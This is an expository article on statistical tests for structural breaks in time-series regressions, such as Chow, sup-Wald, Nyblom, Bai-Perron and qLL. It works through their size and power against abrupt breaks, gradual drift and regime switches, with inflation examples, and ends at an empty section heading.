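# Structural break tests under gradual parameter change and recurrent regime switches

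## What it means for a parameter to change, and for a test to notice

A structural break test is a statistical test of whether the parameters of a time-series model stayed the same over the period the data cover. Economists run such tests before they rely on a fitted equation for forecasts or policy advice. *Tests for constancy of model parameters Over time* (2026) mentions climate research and industrial quality control among the other fields where the same question arises. The best-known tests, published in the 1990s by Donald Andrews and by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, are designed to detect a small number of sudden, lasting shifts. But a parameter can also drift slowly or move back and forth between a few values, which makes a test result much harder to interpret.

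### The regression and the hypothesis

The usual setting is a linear regression in which the coefficients carry a date:

y_t = x_t'β_t + e_t, for t = 1, …, T

Here y_t is the variable of interest in period t, x_t is a list of explanatory variables, β_t is the matching list of coefficients, and e_t is an error that averages zero. The hypothesis of constancy is that β_t equals the same β in every period. The alternative is only that it does not, and this vagueness causes most of the difficulty in testing. *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models* (Elliott and Müller, 2004) points out that β_t can vary in very many ways, and that each specific assumption about how it varies leads to a different testing problem.

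In the simplest case, x_t = 1, so β_t is the average level of y_t. If y_t is quarterly inflation, constancy means that inflation fluctuated around one fixed average for the whole sample. The American record makes this hard to believe. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares actual inflation with the forecasts of the Federal Reserve and of a panel of professional forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low between 1970 and 1980, and then too high for two decades. Unforecastable oil prices explain part of the first error. Still, twenty years of errors with the same sign suggest that the forecasters' idea of normal inflation was out of date.

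How the average changed is a separate question. It may have dropped at one date, declined a little each quarter, or left a high-inflation state it could return to.

The same ambiguity affects richer regressions. In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, Boldea and Hall (2025) cite extensive evidence that the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment, flattened or otherwise changed over time, and that central banks changed how they set interest rates in response to inflation and output. They warn that ignoring such changes leads to incorrect policy recommendations and flawed forecasts.

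### The forms of change

Six cases cover most of what follows. In the table, δ is the total size of a change and T₁, T₂ and so on are dates.

| Form | Formula | What it means for average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting break | β_t = β up to T₁, and β + δ afterwards | It jumps once and stays at the new level |
| Several breaks | β_t = β_j between dates T_(j−1) and T_j | It jumps a few times, each time to a new level |
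| Linear ramp | β_t = β + δ·t/T | It moves by δ/T every quarter |
| Random walk | β_t = β_(t−1) + w_t, with w_t random and averaging zero | It takes a small unpredictable step every quarter, and the steps add up |
| Two-state recurrent switch | β_t = m₁ in state 1, and m₂ in state 2 | It alternates between a low and a high level |
| Changing error variance | β_t = β throughout, while the variance of e_t is σ_t² | It never moves, but quarterly inflation becomes more or less erratic around it |

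The standard assumption for the formula with several breaks, as Casini and Perron (2018) describe it in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, is that the stretches between breaks lengthen in proportion to the sample, so each keeps a fixed share of it. Under recurrent switching, a longer sample contains more switches, but the typical stay in each state does not lengthen.

The ramp and the random walk are both gradual. The ramp stands in for any smooth function of time, and anyone who knows the function can predict its next move, whereas nobody can predict the next step of a random walk. For a random walk, Eliasz and Stock (2005), in *Optimal Tests for Reduced Rank Time Variation in Regression Coefficients*, write constancy as the hypothesis that the change in β_t from one period to the next has zero variance.

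The standard model for recurrent switches is Markov switching, in which an unobserved chain determines the current state and the probability of switching depends only on that state. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, illustrates it with US output. Output grew at an average annual rate of 4.5% in the quarters that the official business-cycle dating committee classed as expansions, and 95% of those quarters were followed by another quarter of expansion. A 0.95 probability of staying in expansion implies that expansions last 1/0.05 = 20 quarters on average, or five years. In recessions, average growth is negative. Hamilton objects that models with one-off breaks make no use of the fact that downturns recur and don't specify how a forecaster should allow for the next change.

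A changing error variance belongs in the catalogue because it can be mistaken for a change in β. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, estimates that the error variance in a forecasting equation for US output growth fell from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 afterwards, part of the calmer period economists call the Great Moderation. Hansen models this as a drop at a single date, but σ_t² could just as well decline gradually over ten years. In either case β is constant, so a sound test of β should reject no more often than it would if the variance were constant too.

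These forms overlap more than the table suggests. Elliott and Müller show this with a small change to the random walk. If the step w_t is nonzero with a small probability p and exactly zero otherwise, the path is flat with occasional jumps, (T − 1)p of them on average. With 100 observations and p = 0.05, that is about five breaks. A Markov chain that can enter state 2 but never leave it produces one lasting break. The published version of their paper, *Efficient tests for general persistent time variation in regression coefficients* (2006), accordingly puts many breaks, few breaks, clustered breaks and smooth transitions into a single class of persistent change. Most Markov switching with recurring states falls outside this class because the parameter keeps returning to a long-run average.

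*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes breaks, smooth paths and switching regimes as different priors about the shape of change, and treats the choice among them as an economic judgment first and a statistical one second. That seems right for modelling, but it helps less with testing, where the analyst often has no firm view of that shape, or may well have the wrong one.

### Size, power and noise

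A test's size is the probability that it rejects constancy when the parameter is constant, and analysts usually set this at 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects constancy when the parameter changes.

Suppose an analyst has 100 quarters of inflation data, with independent quarterly noise that has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and knows that any break must fall at the midpoint. The natural test compares the average of the first 50 quarters with the average of the last 50. Sampling noise gives that difference a standard deviation of 2·√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.4 points, so a test with 5% size rejects when the two averages differ by more than 1.96 × 0.4, or about 0.78 points. If average inflation really fell by 1 point, the measured difference would exceed that threshold in 71% of samples, so the test has 71% power and the analyst would miss the change in the other 29%.

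The number behind the 71% is the noncentrality: the squared size of the change that the test picks up, in units of sampling noise. Here it is (1/0.4)² = 6.25. For one break at a known date it equals

T · π(1 − π) · δ²/σ²

where π is the share of the sample before the break and σ² is the variance of the noise. Power rises with each part of this expression: a longer sample, a break nearer the middle, a larger shift, quieter data. For other forms of change the expression differs, because what counts is how much of the movement shows up in the particular comparison that the test makes.

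Independent noise is a generous assumption. Inflation that is above its average in one quarter tends to be above it in the next, and such runs make an average over 50 quarters less reliable than the formula for independent data implies. The long-run variance corrects for this. It is the variance of a sample mean multiplied by the sample size, with the correlation between periods taken into account. If neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.5 that dies away geometrically, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance and the noncentrality drops to a third. The effect on the midpoint test is large:

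| True fall in average inflation | Power with independent noise | Power with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (this is the size) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 24% | 11% |
| 1 point | 71% | 30% |
| 1.5 points | 96% | 58% |
| 2 points | over 99% | 82% |

The last column assumes that the analyst knows the long-run variance. An analyst who overlooked the correlation would reject a true hypothesis of constancy about 26% of the time instead of 5%. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the long-run variance from the same data that may contain the change.

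Low power is a practical problem. Hansen (1992) tested whether the year-to-year persistence of US output growth was constant from 1889 to 1987. Separate estimates for three subperiods suggested a substantial shift, yet the test did not reject constancy. In Hansen's simulations, at a nominal size of 10%, the test rejected in 11% of samples when the parameters were constant and in 30% when the persistence coefficient varied. When the error variance varied too, the rejection rate fell back to 11%. A failure to reject in such a sample is therefore very weak evidence that the coefficient was constant.

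Theorists who compare tests face the opposite problem, which is too much power. If the fall in inflation stays at 1 point while the sample grows from 100 quarters to 400, the noncentrality in the independent case rises from 6.25 to 25, and power passes 99%. With enough data, any reasonable test would detect the shift almost surely, so the tests could not be told apart by their power. Theorists therefore assume a change that shrinks as the sample grows, called a local alternative. Elliott and Müller write the single break as a shift of c/√T, with c fixed. Quadrupling the sample then halves the shift, the noncentrality stays at 6.25, and differences between tests remain visible however large T becomes. For a random walk, the individual steps have to shrink faster, in proportion to 1/T, because T of them accumulate. *Difference-based covariance matrix estimate in time series nonparametric regression*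 (2023) uses a form that covers any shape, β(t) = β + L·g(t), where g is the shape of the path and L is its scale, which may shrink with the sample. Results of this kind are a guide to changes that are hard to detect, but they may not carry over to large ones.

### Why it matters whether a change lasts

Which changes a test ought to detect depends on why anyone runs it. Elliott and Müller give three motives.

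The stability of a relationship can be of interest in itself. A central bank that bases policy on the link between money and output wants to know whether any stable link exists in the long run, so the relevant alternative hypothesis is a permanent change.

Forecasting is another reason to test for parameter change. If the relationship has changed, the forecaster should give recent observations more weight than old ones and report wider intervals. Permanent changes are the most harmful to ignore, because they bias forecasts even at long horizons.

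The last motive is to know what an estimate means. If β_t jumps around its average independently each period, the average is still a meaningful coefficient, and the jumps act as extra noise. If β_t follows a random walk, the full-sample average does not describe the effect of x_t at any particular time, and the usual tests on it are no longer justified. *Time-Varying Parameter Regressions with Stationary Persistent Data* (Hu, Kasparis and Wang, 2025) also finds that neglecting time variation in the coefficients harms inference in several ways.

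All three motives grow stronger the more persistent the change, and Elliott and Müller conclude that a useful test should concentrate its power on permanent changes. Their argument is convincing for long forecast horizons but weaker for short ones, as Hamilton's switching model shows. In that model, the effect of the current state on the forecast is multiplied, for each period ahead, by the probability of staying in state 1 minus the probability of moving there from state 2. If each state has a 0.95 probability of continuing, that factor is 0.9. Knowing the current state is then almost as useful for next quarter's forecast as knowing about a lasting break, but only about 12% of the effect is left five years ahead. Someone who forecasts one quarter ahead therefore has good reason to care about switches that a test for permanent change is not designed to detect.

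Hansen notes that changes in variance need not affect point forecasts but do affect forecast intervals. On the output figures above, an interval based on the pre-1983 variance would be about 1.7 times as wide as it should be for the later period. Rossi adds that forecast accuracy can change while β is constant, and can stay the same while β changes if other changes offset the effect. A test of β therefore checks a forecasting model only indirectly.

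The tests in common use do not cover all six forms equally. Andrews's sup-Wald test is designed to detect a single lasting break, Bai and Perron's UDmax test several lasting breaks, and Elliott and Müller's qLL test persistent change of any shape. Researchers still tend to study the forms one at a time. Boldea and Hall restrict their guide to abrupt changes. *Testing for Smooth Structural Change in Cointegrated Systems* (2026) goes further and uses two tests, so that the same smooth path counts as a change to be detected under the first and as "no break" under the second. Someone with a series of inflation rates seldom knows which form applies, so the question is what a test built for one form of change detects when the true change takes another.

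## How the tests are computed

### One candidate date

The comparison of average inflation before and after the midpoint, with its cut-off at 1.96 standard errors, is a simple case of a test that Gregory Chow published in 1960. Chow's test needs one candidate date, which the analyst has to name in advance. As Zivot (2003) sets it out in *Lectures on Structural Change*, the analyst fits the regression three times: to the whole sample, to the observations before the date, and to those after it. Each fit leaves a sum of squared residuals, SSR. With T observations and k coefficients, the statistic is

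F = [(SSR_all − SSR_before − SSR_after)/k] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after)/(T − 2k)]

Two separate fits can never have a larger sum of squared residuals than the single fit, so the numerator is never negative. The test rejects constancy when the improvement is too large to attribute to chance. If the coefficients are constant, the Wald statistic, W = k·F, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom in large samples. With one coefficient, W is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the variance of that difference, and its 5% critical value is 3.84, or 1.96².

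The critical value of 3.84 is valid only if the break date was not chosen from the data. Hansen notes that an arbitrary date, such as the midpoint, is legitimate but gives the test low power against many other shifts. Picking the date from a plot of the series invalidates the critical value, because the analyst may have found the point where chance alone made the series look most broken. A date taken from history is safe only if the analyst would have chosen it without knowing what the series did next. Hansen's example of a date that fails this condition is the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown in output because output slowed afterwards.

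### Searching over dates

In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed computing the statistic at every possible date and keeping the largest value. Few people used the idea for the next thirty years, because nobody knew what critical value to compare the maximum with. Andrews's 1993 paper gave a general answer. If λ is the share of the sample before the candidate date, the sup-Wald statistic is

sup-W = the largest W(λ) for λ between ε and 1 − ε

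where ε is the trimming. The sup-F statistic is the same thing divided by k.

With one coefficient and 15% trimming, the 5% critical value in Andrews's original table is 8.85. When the coefficient is constant, W exceeds 8.85 at any single date fixed in advance in 0.3% of samples. The maximum of W exceeds it in 5% of samples because it is taken over many dates. An analyst who searched the middle 70% of the sample but used the single-date critical value of 3.84 would reject constancy in roughly 40% of samples where the coefficient is constant.

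The penalty would be larger still if the chances were independent. In a sample of 100 there are about 70 candidate dates, and 70 independent tests would require a critical value of about 11.4. But moving the date by one quarter transfers a single observation from one subsample to the other, so W changes little from each date to the next. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, work from the exact large-sample description of this dependence. For one coefficient, W(λ) behaves like

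B(λ)² / (λ(1 − λ))

where B is a Brownian bridge, the continuous version of a random walk that starts at zero and must end at zero. At each λ this ratio has the familiar chi-squared distribution, but its maximum over a range of λ does not. The maximum depends only on the number of coefficients and the trimming, so one set of tables serves every application that meets the assumptions.

The simulated values below come from Andrews (2003), a correction to *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The numerical values come from Anatolyev and Kosenok, except for the ordinary chi-squared value in the first row.

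| Candidate dates, as a share of the sample | 5% critical value, simulated | 5% critical value, numerical |
|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 3.79 | 3.84 |
| 49% to 51% | 4.60 | |
| 40% to 60% | 6.40 | |
| 25% to 75% | 7.87 | 8.04 |
| 15% to 85% | 8.68 | 8.86 |
| 5% to 95% | 9.71 | 9.90 |

Even a tiny search is costly: a window of 2% of the sample raises the critical value by about a fifth.

For 15% trimming, Andrews's correction replaced the original cut-off of 8.85 with 8.68, but the numerical answer is 8.86. The correction used 100,000 simulated samples instead of 10,000, so it should be more accurate. However, both simulations evaluated the Brownian bridge on a grid of 3,600 points, and a maximum over a grid misses peaks that fall between the points. The original figure seems to be close to the numerical answer partly by luck. The difference matters little, because a nominal 5% test with the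 cut-off at 8.68 has a true size of about 5.4%. A more important error affects regressions with eight coefficients. Andrews reports that the 1993 values for these were too low and gave a nominal 5% test a true size of 8.4%.

Trimming is necessary because W becomes erratic near the ends of the sample, where one of the two estimates rests on only a few observations. As ε shrinks towards zero, the critical value rises without limit. Zivot repeats Andrews's recommendation of 15% when nothing is known about the break date. In a sample of 100 quarters, the test then cannot consider break dates in the last 15 quarters, almost four years, which is a drawback for a forecaster who mostly wants to know whether something changed recently.

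Testing more coefficients also raises the critical value. With ten coefficients and 15% trimming, Zivot lists 27.03 when searching for the break date and 18.3 when the date is known. Hansen (1995), in *Approximate Asymptotic P-Values for Structural Change Tests*, provides numerical approximations that let software calculate p-values without tables.

### Averages in place of the maximum

The maximum is only one way to combine the statistics from different dates, and there is no general reason for it to be the best. A break date means nothing when there is no break, and this undermines the usual proofs that Wald and likelihood ratio tests are optimal. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, therefore chose a different standard. They assigned weights to the possible dates and sizes of a break and derived the tests with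 the highest average power under those weights. With equal weights on all admissible dates, two statistics result:

Mean-W = the average of W(λ) over the candidate dates

Exp-W = the logarithm of the average of exp(W(λ)/2) over the candidate dates

Mean-W is the better choice against very small breaks and Exp-W against larger ones, because the exponential function gives more weight to high values of W. If W is 4 at one date and 16 at another, the second date counts four times as much as the first in Mean-W but about 400 times as much in Exp-W. A single high peak therefore dominates Exp-W, much as it determines the maximum. Casini and Perron advise applied researchers to use the sup or exponential version and avoid the mean. They base this advice on a comparison that holds the break size fixed as the sample grows, which is a different standard from Andrews and Ploberger's.

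Jukka Nyblom's test of 1989 needs no candidate dates at all. Nyblom started from a parameter that follows a random walk, or more generally a martingale, meaning that its next change is always unpredictable. The test uses the residuals ê_t from a single regression over the whole sample. For one coefficient,

C_t = x_1·ê_1 + … + x_t·ê_t

L = (C_1² + … + C_T²) / (T²·V)

where V is the average of (x_t·ê_t)² if the errors are uncorrelated. Least squares forces the cumulative sum C_t to return to zero at the end of the sample. If the coefficient is constant, C_t wanders around zero on the way there. If average inflation fell halfway through, the residuals are mostly positive in the first half and mostly negative in the second, so C_t climbs to a high peak and comes back down. Large values of L therefore point to a change. Hansen lists 5% critical values of 0.470 for one parameter and 0.749 for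 two, and suggests "above one half" as a rule of thumb for one.

Hansen also applies the statistic to each parameter separately, including the error variance, where ê_t² minus its average replaces x_t·ê_t. In an example from Zivot's lectures, these separate statistics change the interpretation. The model predicts the monthly forward discount between the dollar and the German mark (the gap between the forward and spot exchange rates) from the previous month's discount. The sup-F test strongly rejects constancy, and the estimated break date is May 1989. Hansen's statistics are 0.382 for the intercept, 0.147 for the persistence coefficient and 2.94 for the error variance. Only the variance statistic exceeds the critical value of 0.470, so the apparent break in the coefficients may have come from a change in volatility.

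### Several breaks

In 1998, Bai and Perron extended Quandt's search to several break dates at once. To test constancy against exactly k breaks, the analyst finds the k dates that minimise the total squared residuals over the k + 1 segments. The analyst then calculates the Wald statistic for the hypothesis that all segments share the same coefficients, and divides it by k. Each segment must contain at least a share ε of the sample, a requirement that serves the same purpose as trimming in the one-break test. Boldea and Hall note that the usual 15% allows at most five breaks, since six breaks would create seven segments and require 105% of the data.

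Elliott and Müller count 75,287,520 ways to choose five break dates out of 100, ignoring any minimum segment length. If every segment must contain at least 15 observations, only 3,003 of those combinations remain, and a computer could try them all. Trying every combination becomes harder with a shorter minimum or more data. There are about 17 million combinations with 100 observations and a 5% minimum, and 1.2 million with 400 observations and a 15% minimum.

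Dynamic programming, a method of building the solution to a large problem from the stored solutions of smaller ones, makes all of these cases easy. The analyst first computes the squared residuals for every possible segment, of which a sample of 100 has at most 100 × 101/2 = 5,050. The next step is to find, for every end date n, the best single break in the data up to n. To place two breaks in the data up to n, the computer tries each possible date j for the last one and adds two numbers it has already stored:

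SSR₂(n) = the smallest value, over j, of SSR₁(j) + SSR(j + 1, n)

Here SSR₁(j) is the SSR for the data up to date j with the best single break, and SSR(j + 1, n) is the SSR for the segment after it. The result for three breaks follows from the result for two in the same way, and so on. The method gives the exact minimum because, once the last break is at j, nothing after j affects where the earlier breaks should go. Boldea and Hall say the whole computation takes on the order of T³ operations, whatever the number of breaks. That is fast enough to repeat on hundreds of artificial samples, and they recommend always finding critical values by such simulation (the bootstrap).

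When the Wald statistic is corrected for correlated errors, the dates that minimise squared residuals may not maximise it, so the shortcut may not find its exact maximum. The usual solution is to use those dates anyway and compute the corrected statistic there. *Rbreak* (2026), which describes software for models with restrictions across segments, justifies this on the grounds that the estimated dates, as shares of the sample, remain reliable even with correlated errors, so the shortcut and exact maximisation agree in large samples.

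Few analysts know the number of breaks in advance, so the UDmax test takes the largest of the statistics for one break, two breaks and so on up to a maximum M. Each statistic must be divided by its number of breaks, because an additional break nearly always reduces the squared residuals and the model with the most breaks would otherwise nearly always have the largest statistic. The division overcorrects somewhat and tilts UDmax towards few breaks. The WDmax variant reweights the statistics by the ratio of their critical values, so that each number of breaks has the same chance of a false alarm when tested alone. *sysbreak* (2026) applies WDmax to systems of several equations. Casini and Perron consider M = 5 sufficient for most purposes and note that the critical values hardly change for larger M.

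A rejection by UDmax means that there is at least one break. To estimate how many, Bai and Perron test ℓ breaks against ℓ + 1. They divide the sample at the ℓ estimated dates, run a one-break test inside each of the ℓ + 1 segments, and take the largest statistic. If it is significant, they add a break and repeat. The critical value has to allow for choosing the largest of ℓ + 1 statistics. The large-sample critical values are unreliable when segments are short, so *sysbreak* shrinks each statistic by a factor that depends on the segment's length.

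This sequence may find too many breaks, because each step can produce a false alarm. For a sequence of up to five tests, Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level at each step to keep the overall size below 5%. The sequence may also stop too early. Casini and Perron give the example of a parameter that shifts and later shifts back, which a one-break test can easily miss at the first step. They advise running UDmax first and, if it rejects, starting the sequence from a number of breaks above zero.

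### The qLL test

Elliott and Müller's test involves no search. Its name stands for "quasi-local-level", after a model in which the level of a series follows a random walk. The computation has six steps:

1. Regress y_t on x_t over the whole sample and keep the residuals ê_t.
2. Estimate V, the long-run variance of x_t·ê_t. (How to estimate it is a serious problem, which a later section takes up.)
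3. Standardise: compute û_t = V^(−1/2)·x_t·ê_t. With k coefficients, this gives k separate series.
4. Set r = 1 − 10/T. For each series, start from w_1 = û_1 and compute w_t = r·w_(t−1) + û_t − û_(t−1).
5. Regress each series w_t on r^t without an intercept, and add up the squared residuals from all k regressions.
6. Multiply this total by r and subtract the sum of all the û_t².

The steps can be read as a comparison of two forecasts. The first assumes that the level is constant. The second assumes that the level takes a small random step every period, so it uses a weighted average of past observations in which older ones count less. The series w_t in step 4 contains the second forecast's errors. Step 5 allows for the unknown starting level. Step 6 compares the two sets of errors, after a small adjustment because the second forecast's errors are slightly noisier even when its assumption is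 correct. The test rejects constancy when the result is strongly negative, because this means that the second forecast was clearly more accurate.

The constant 10 sets the amount of drift the test is designed to detect. At this setting, the steps have a standard deviation 10/T times that of the noise. For 100 quarters of inflation with noise of 2 points, the steps are 0.2 points a quarter and typically add up to a change of about 2 points over the sample. The true drift may be larger or smaller, but the choice of 10 affects only power, because the test's size does not depend on the drift.

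In Elliott and Müller's table, the 5% critical value for one coefficient is −8.36, and the test rejects when the statistic is below it. The 10% and 1% values are −7.14 and −11.05, and the 5% value for two coefficients is −14.32. In *On the Usefulness or Lack Thereof of Optimality Criteria for Structural Change Tests*, Perron and Yamamoto (2012) omit the minus sign and say the test rejects when the statistic is less than 8.36, which, taken literally, would mean rejecting almost every time.

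The qLL test's formula comes from a random walk, but Elliott and Müller designed the test for a broad class of persistent changes, both gradual and discrete. The class includes a coefficient that adjusts to an oil shock over several quarters and one that changes every sixteen quarters, after a presidential election. They prove that, in large samples, the test is close to the best available against the whole class. A process with exactly one break, however long the sample, is formally outside the class.

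### A common ingredient

All these statistics use the data in nearly the same way. For one coefficient, define the scaled partial sum

m(λ) = (x_1·ê_1 + … + x_n·ê_n) / √(T·V), with n = λT

The quantity m is Nyblom's cumulative sum, measured in units of sampling noise. Elliott and Müller show that, in large samples and for small changes, several of the tests depend only on m. The same algebra gives this result for the other tests.

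| Test | Statistic as a function of the partial sums | 5% critical value, one coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chow | m(λ)²/(λ(1 − λ)) at one named λ | 3.84 |
| sup-Wald | Largest m(λ)²/(λ(1 − λ)) over the candidate dates | 8.85 (15% trimming) |
| Mean-W | Average of m(λ)²/(λ(1 − λ)) | Depends on trimming |
| Exp-W | Logarithm of the average of exp(½·m(λ)²/(λ(1 − λ))) | Depends on trimming |
| Nyblom | Average of m(λ)² over the whole sample | 0.470 |
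| Bai-Perron, k breaks | Largest value, over sets of k dates, of (1/k) times the sum over segments of (change in m across the segment)²/(segment's share of the sample) | Depends on k and minimum length |
| UDmax | Largest of the Bai-Perron statistics for 1 to M breaks | Depends on M and minimum length |
| qLL | Quadratic function of m(λ) minus an exponentially weighted sum of its earlier values | −8.36 (reject below) |

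The factor λ(1 − λ) explains some of the differences between the tests. Because m must be zero at both ends of the sample, it is small near the ends even when a break lies there. The Wald-type tests divide by λ(1 − λ) to compensate, but Nyblom's test does not. Elliott and Müller find that Nyblom's test does relatively well against a break at the midpoint, and the sup-F test against a late one.

Critical values of statistics with different scales, such as sup-Wald and qLL, are not comparable. Perron and Yamamoto chose 15% trimming for their comparison so that the sup-Wald critical value, 8.85, would be close in magnitude to the qLL test's 8.36, and they add that this slightly favours the qLL test. A fair comparison requires only that both tests have the same size, not that their critical values be similar.

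The formulas in the table use a single estimate of noise throughout, whereas a Wald test may estimate it separately at each candidate date, after allowing for a break there. This choice matters for large changes, but for small ones the results are nearly the same.

### What a one-break test picks up from any path

The partial sums make it possible to calculate how strongly a one-break test responds to a change of any shape. Take the case x_t = 1, and let the average of the series follow a path g over the sample, so that y_t = g(t/T) + e_t, with independent noise of variance σ². Write ḡ for the average of g over the whole sample. The regression estimates one constant level, and its residual is

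ê_t = [g(t/T) − ḡ] + [e_t − ē]

where ē is the average of the noise. Now add up the residuals from the start to date λT. The first bracket contributes T·S(λ), where

S(λ) = the integral of g(s) − ḡ from s = 0 to s = λ

In words, S(λ) is the accumulated deviation of the path from its own average up to that point. The second bracket contributes pure noise. Its variance is T·σ²·λ(1 − λ), which is largest in the middle and zero at both ends. A one-break test at λ therefore has noncentrality

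**T·S(λ)² / (λ(1 − λ)·σ²)**

For a single break of size δ at π, the accumulated deviation at the true date is −δπ(1 − π), and the expression reduces to the earlier formula T·π(1 − π)·δ²/σ². If the noise is correlated, the long-run variance replaces σ². For a slope coefficient, the regressor's average squared value multiplies the expression, provided this average is stable over the sample.

In the inflation example, where the mean falls by 1 point at the midpoint, a test at the true date has a noncentrality of 6.25 and 71% power. If the analyst instead tests for a break one quarter of the way through the sample, the accumulated deviation is half as large, the noncentrality drops to 2.08, and power falls to 30%. The sup-Wald test doesn't require the analyst to choose a date, but its critical value is higher, at 8.85. The statistic at the true date alone exceeds that value in 32% of samples,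 and the other candidate dates raise the test's power somewhat above 32%.

If inflation falls by 1 point for the middle third of the sample and then returns to its old level, the best one-break comparison has a noncentrality of 1.39, whereas a two-break test at the correct dates has 5.56, four times as much. The below-average stretch in the middle cancels the positive deviation that built up before it, so S(λ) never grows large. Casini and Perron had this case in mind when they warned against relying on the one-break test to start the sequence.

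A one-break test can in principle respond to any path that varies within the range of dates it searches, because S(λ) is zero throughout that range only if g is constant there and equal to its full-sample average. How strongly the test responds depends on how long g stays above or below that average before deviations in the opposite direction cancel the earlier ones.

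## What a break test picks up when a parameter drifts slowly

Suppose average inflation rises by 2 percentage points over 100 quarters. It might jump by the full amount after quarter 50, or climb in a straight line by 0.02 points a quarter. The quarterly noise is independent and has a standard deviation σ of 2 points, so the total change δ equals σ. A test built for a single break assumes a jump, so it is misspecified for the steady climb. The difference in its power between the two cases can be calculated exactly.

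### A ramp and a jump of the same total size

The midpoint test compares average inflation in the two halves of the sample. With the 2-point jump, these averages differ by the full 2 points. With the 2-point ramp, inflation averages 0.5 points above its starting level in the first half and 1.5 points above it in the second, so the averages differ by only 1 point. The test therefore has the same noncentrality (6.25) and power (71%) for a 2-point ramp as for a 1-point jump. For the 2-point jump, the noncentrality is 25 and the power is 99.9%.

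The formula for the accumulated deviation S(λ) gives the same result for any candidate date. With g(s) = δ·s, the deviation is S(λ) = −δλ(1 − λ)/2, and the noncentrality of a one-break test at λ is

T · δ² · λ(1 − λ) / (4σ²)

Suppose a mean drifts linearly by a total of δ over T observations with independent errors of variance σ². The noncentrality parameter of a test for a single break in the mean is largest when the test splits the sample at the midpoint, where it equals T·δ²/(16σ²). If the mean instead jumps by δ at the midpoint, the parameter there is T·δ²/(4σ²), four times as large.

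The test accounts for only part of this gap. The highest noncentrality that any test aimed at a single pattern of change can reach is T/σ² times the variance of the path, meaning the average squared distance of g from its own mean. A test reaches this maximum only if it is aimed at exactly the right pattern. The variance is δ²/4 for the jump but only δ²/12 for the ramp, because the jump is always δ/2 from its mean, while the ramp is that far away only at its endpoints. The best single step captures δ²/16 of the ramp's δ²/12, or 75%.

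A simple test for the ramp is to add t as an explanatory variable and test whether its coefficient is zero. The table compares this trend test with the midpoint test, both at 5% size.

| True change of 2 points | Signal available | Test | Signal picked up | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the midpoint | 25 | Midpoint step | 25 | 99.9% |
| Jump at the midpoint | 25 | Linear trend | 18.75 | 99.1% |
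| Ramp over the whole sample | 8.33 | Linear trend | 8.33 | 82% |
| Ramp over the whole sample | 8.33 | Midpoint step | 6.25 | 71% |

The fourfold gap between 25 and 6.25 has two parts. A factor of 3 arises because a ramp contains less signal than a jump of the same height, and no choice of test can recover it. The remaining factor of 4/3 comes from using a test designed for a jump on a ramp. If the total rise stays at 2 points, an analyst who uses the step test on a ramp needs a third more observations to match the power of the trend test, and four times as many to match the step test's power against a jump. Tests built for smooth change may recover some of the quarter of the ramp's signal that the step test misses, but no more than that quarter.

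Whether break tests lose power against gradual change also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. The table holds the total change fixed. A ramp with the same variance as the 2-point jump would rise by 3.46 points, and the midpoint test would detect it 99% of the time. Fixing the total change is useful for finding how soon a policy change of known eventual size becomes visible, while fixing the variance is useful for finding how well the test works on an unfamiliar shape.

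Correlated noise lowers power more here than testing for the wrong shape of change does. If neighbouring quarters have the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, all the noncentralities fall to a third. Power against the ramp is then 38% for the trend test and 30% for the midpoint test, even if the analyst knows the long-run variance.

### Shorter transitions and more breaks

A ramp that fills the sample is an extreme case. Policy changes and new technologies often take effect over some years and then settle. Suppose inflation rises linearly by 2 points within a window centred on the sample's midpoint and is flat before and after it. If δ is the size of the rise and w is the window's share of the sample, the path's variance is δ²(1/4 − w/6), and the two half-sample averages differ by δ(1 − w/2).

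| Length of the transition | Signal available | Picked up by the midpoint test | Share | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 25 | 25 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 5 years | 21.7 | 20.3 | 93% | 99% |
| 10 years | 18.3 | 16.0 | 87% | 98% |
| 20 years | 11.7 | 9.0 | 77% | 85% |
| 25 years (whole sample) | 8.3 | 6.3 | 75% | 71% |

A break test can detect a gradual ten-year transition in a 25-year sample almost as well as an abrupt break. The loss of power becomes serious only when the drift takes up most of the sample.

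Fitting more breaks follows a ramp more closely, but each additional break also raises the critical value. If m equal segments each have their own level, they leave 1/m² of the ramp's variance unexplained, so two breaks capture 89% of the variance and five capture 97%. With two breaks at known dates, one third and two thirds of the way through, the noncentrality rises from 6.25 to 7.41, but the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 to 5.99. Power is then 68%, slightly below the 71% of a single break. The UDmax test's ability to fit several breaks is valuable when a path reverses direction but adds little when it climbs steadily.

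Not knowing the break date reduces the power to detect a ramp only a little. With a 2-point ramp, the Wald statistic at the midpoint exceeds the sup-Wald critical value of 8.85 in 32% of samples, the same as with a 1-point jump. But a quarter of the way through the sample, the noncentrality is still 4.69 for the ramp and only 2.08 for the jump. Many candidate dates therefore have a fair chance of producing a large statistic under the ramp. The sup-Wald test's power against the ramp is roughly 70% in a large-sample approximation, close to that of the midpoint test, which has a lower critical value but uses only one date.

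### When the drift is random

A random walk takes a different path in each sample, so the signal also varies and can't be calculated from one fixed path. In this example, the qLL test is tuned for a drift with steps of 0.2 points a quarter, which typically add up to about 2 points.

The available signal averages 16.7, and the midpoint test picks up half of it, 8.33. A fixed change with a noncentrality of 8.33 would give 82% power, but the test has 52% power against the random walk. Power is lower because some walks stay near their starting level or return to it, which makes them hard to detect. Other walks travel far and are easy to detect, but they cannot make up for the hard ones once their detection probability is close to one. Power also rises slowly as the random drift grows, because there are always some paths that barely differ from a constant.

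### Why the pattern of change may not matter

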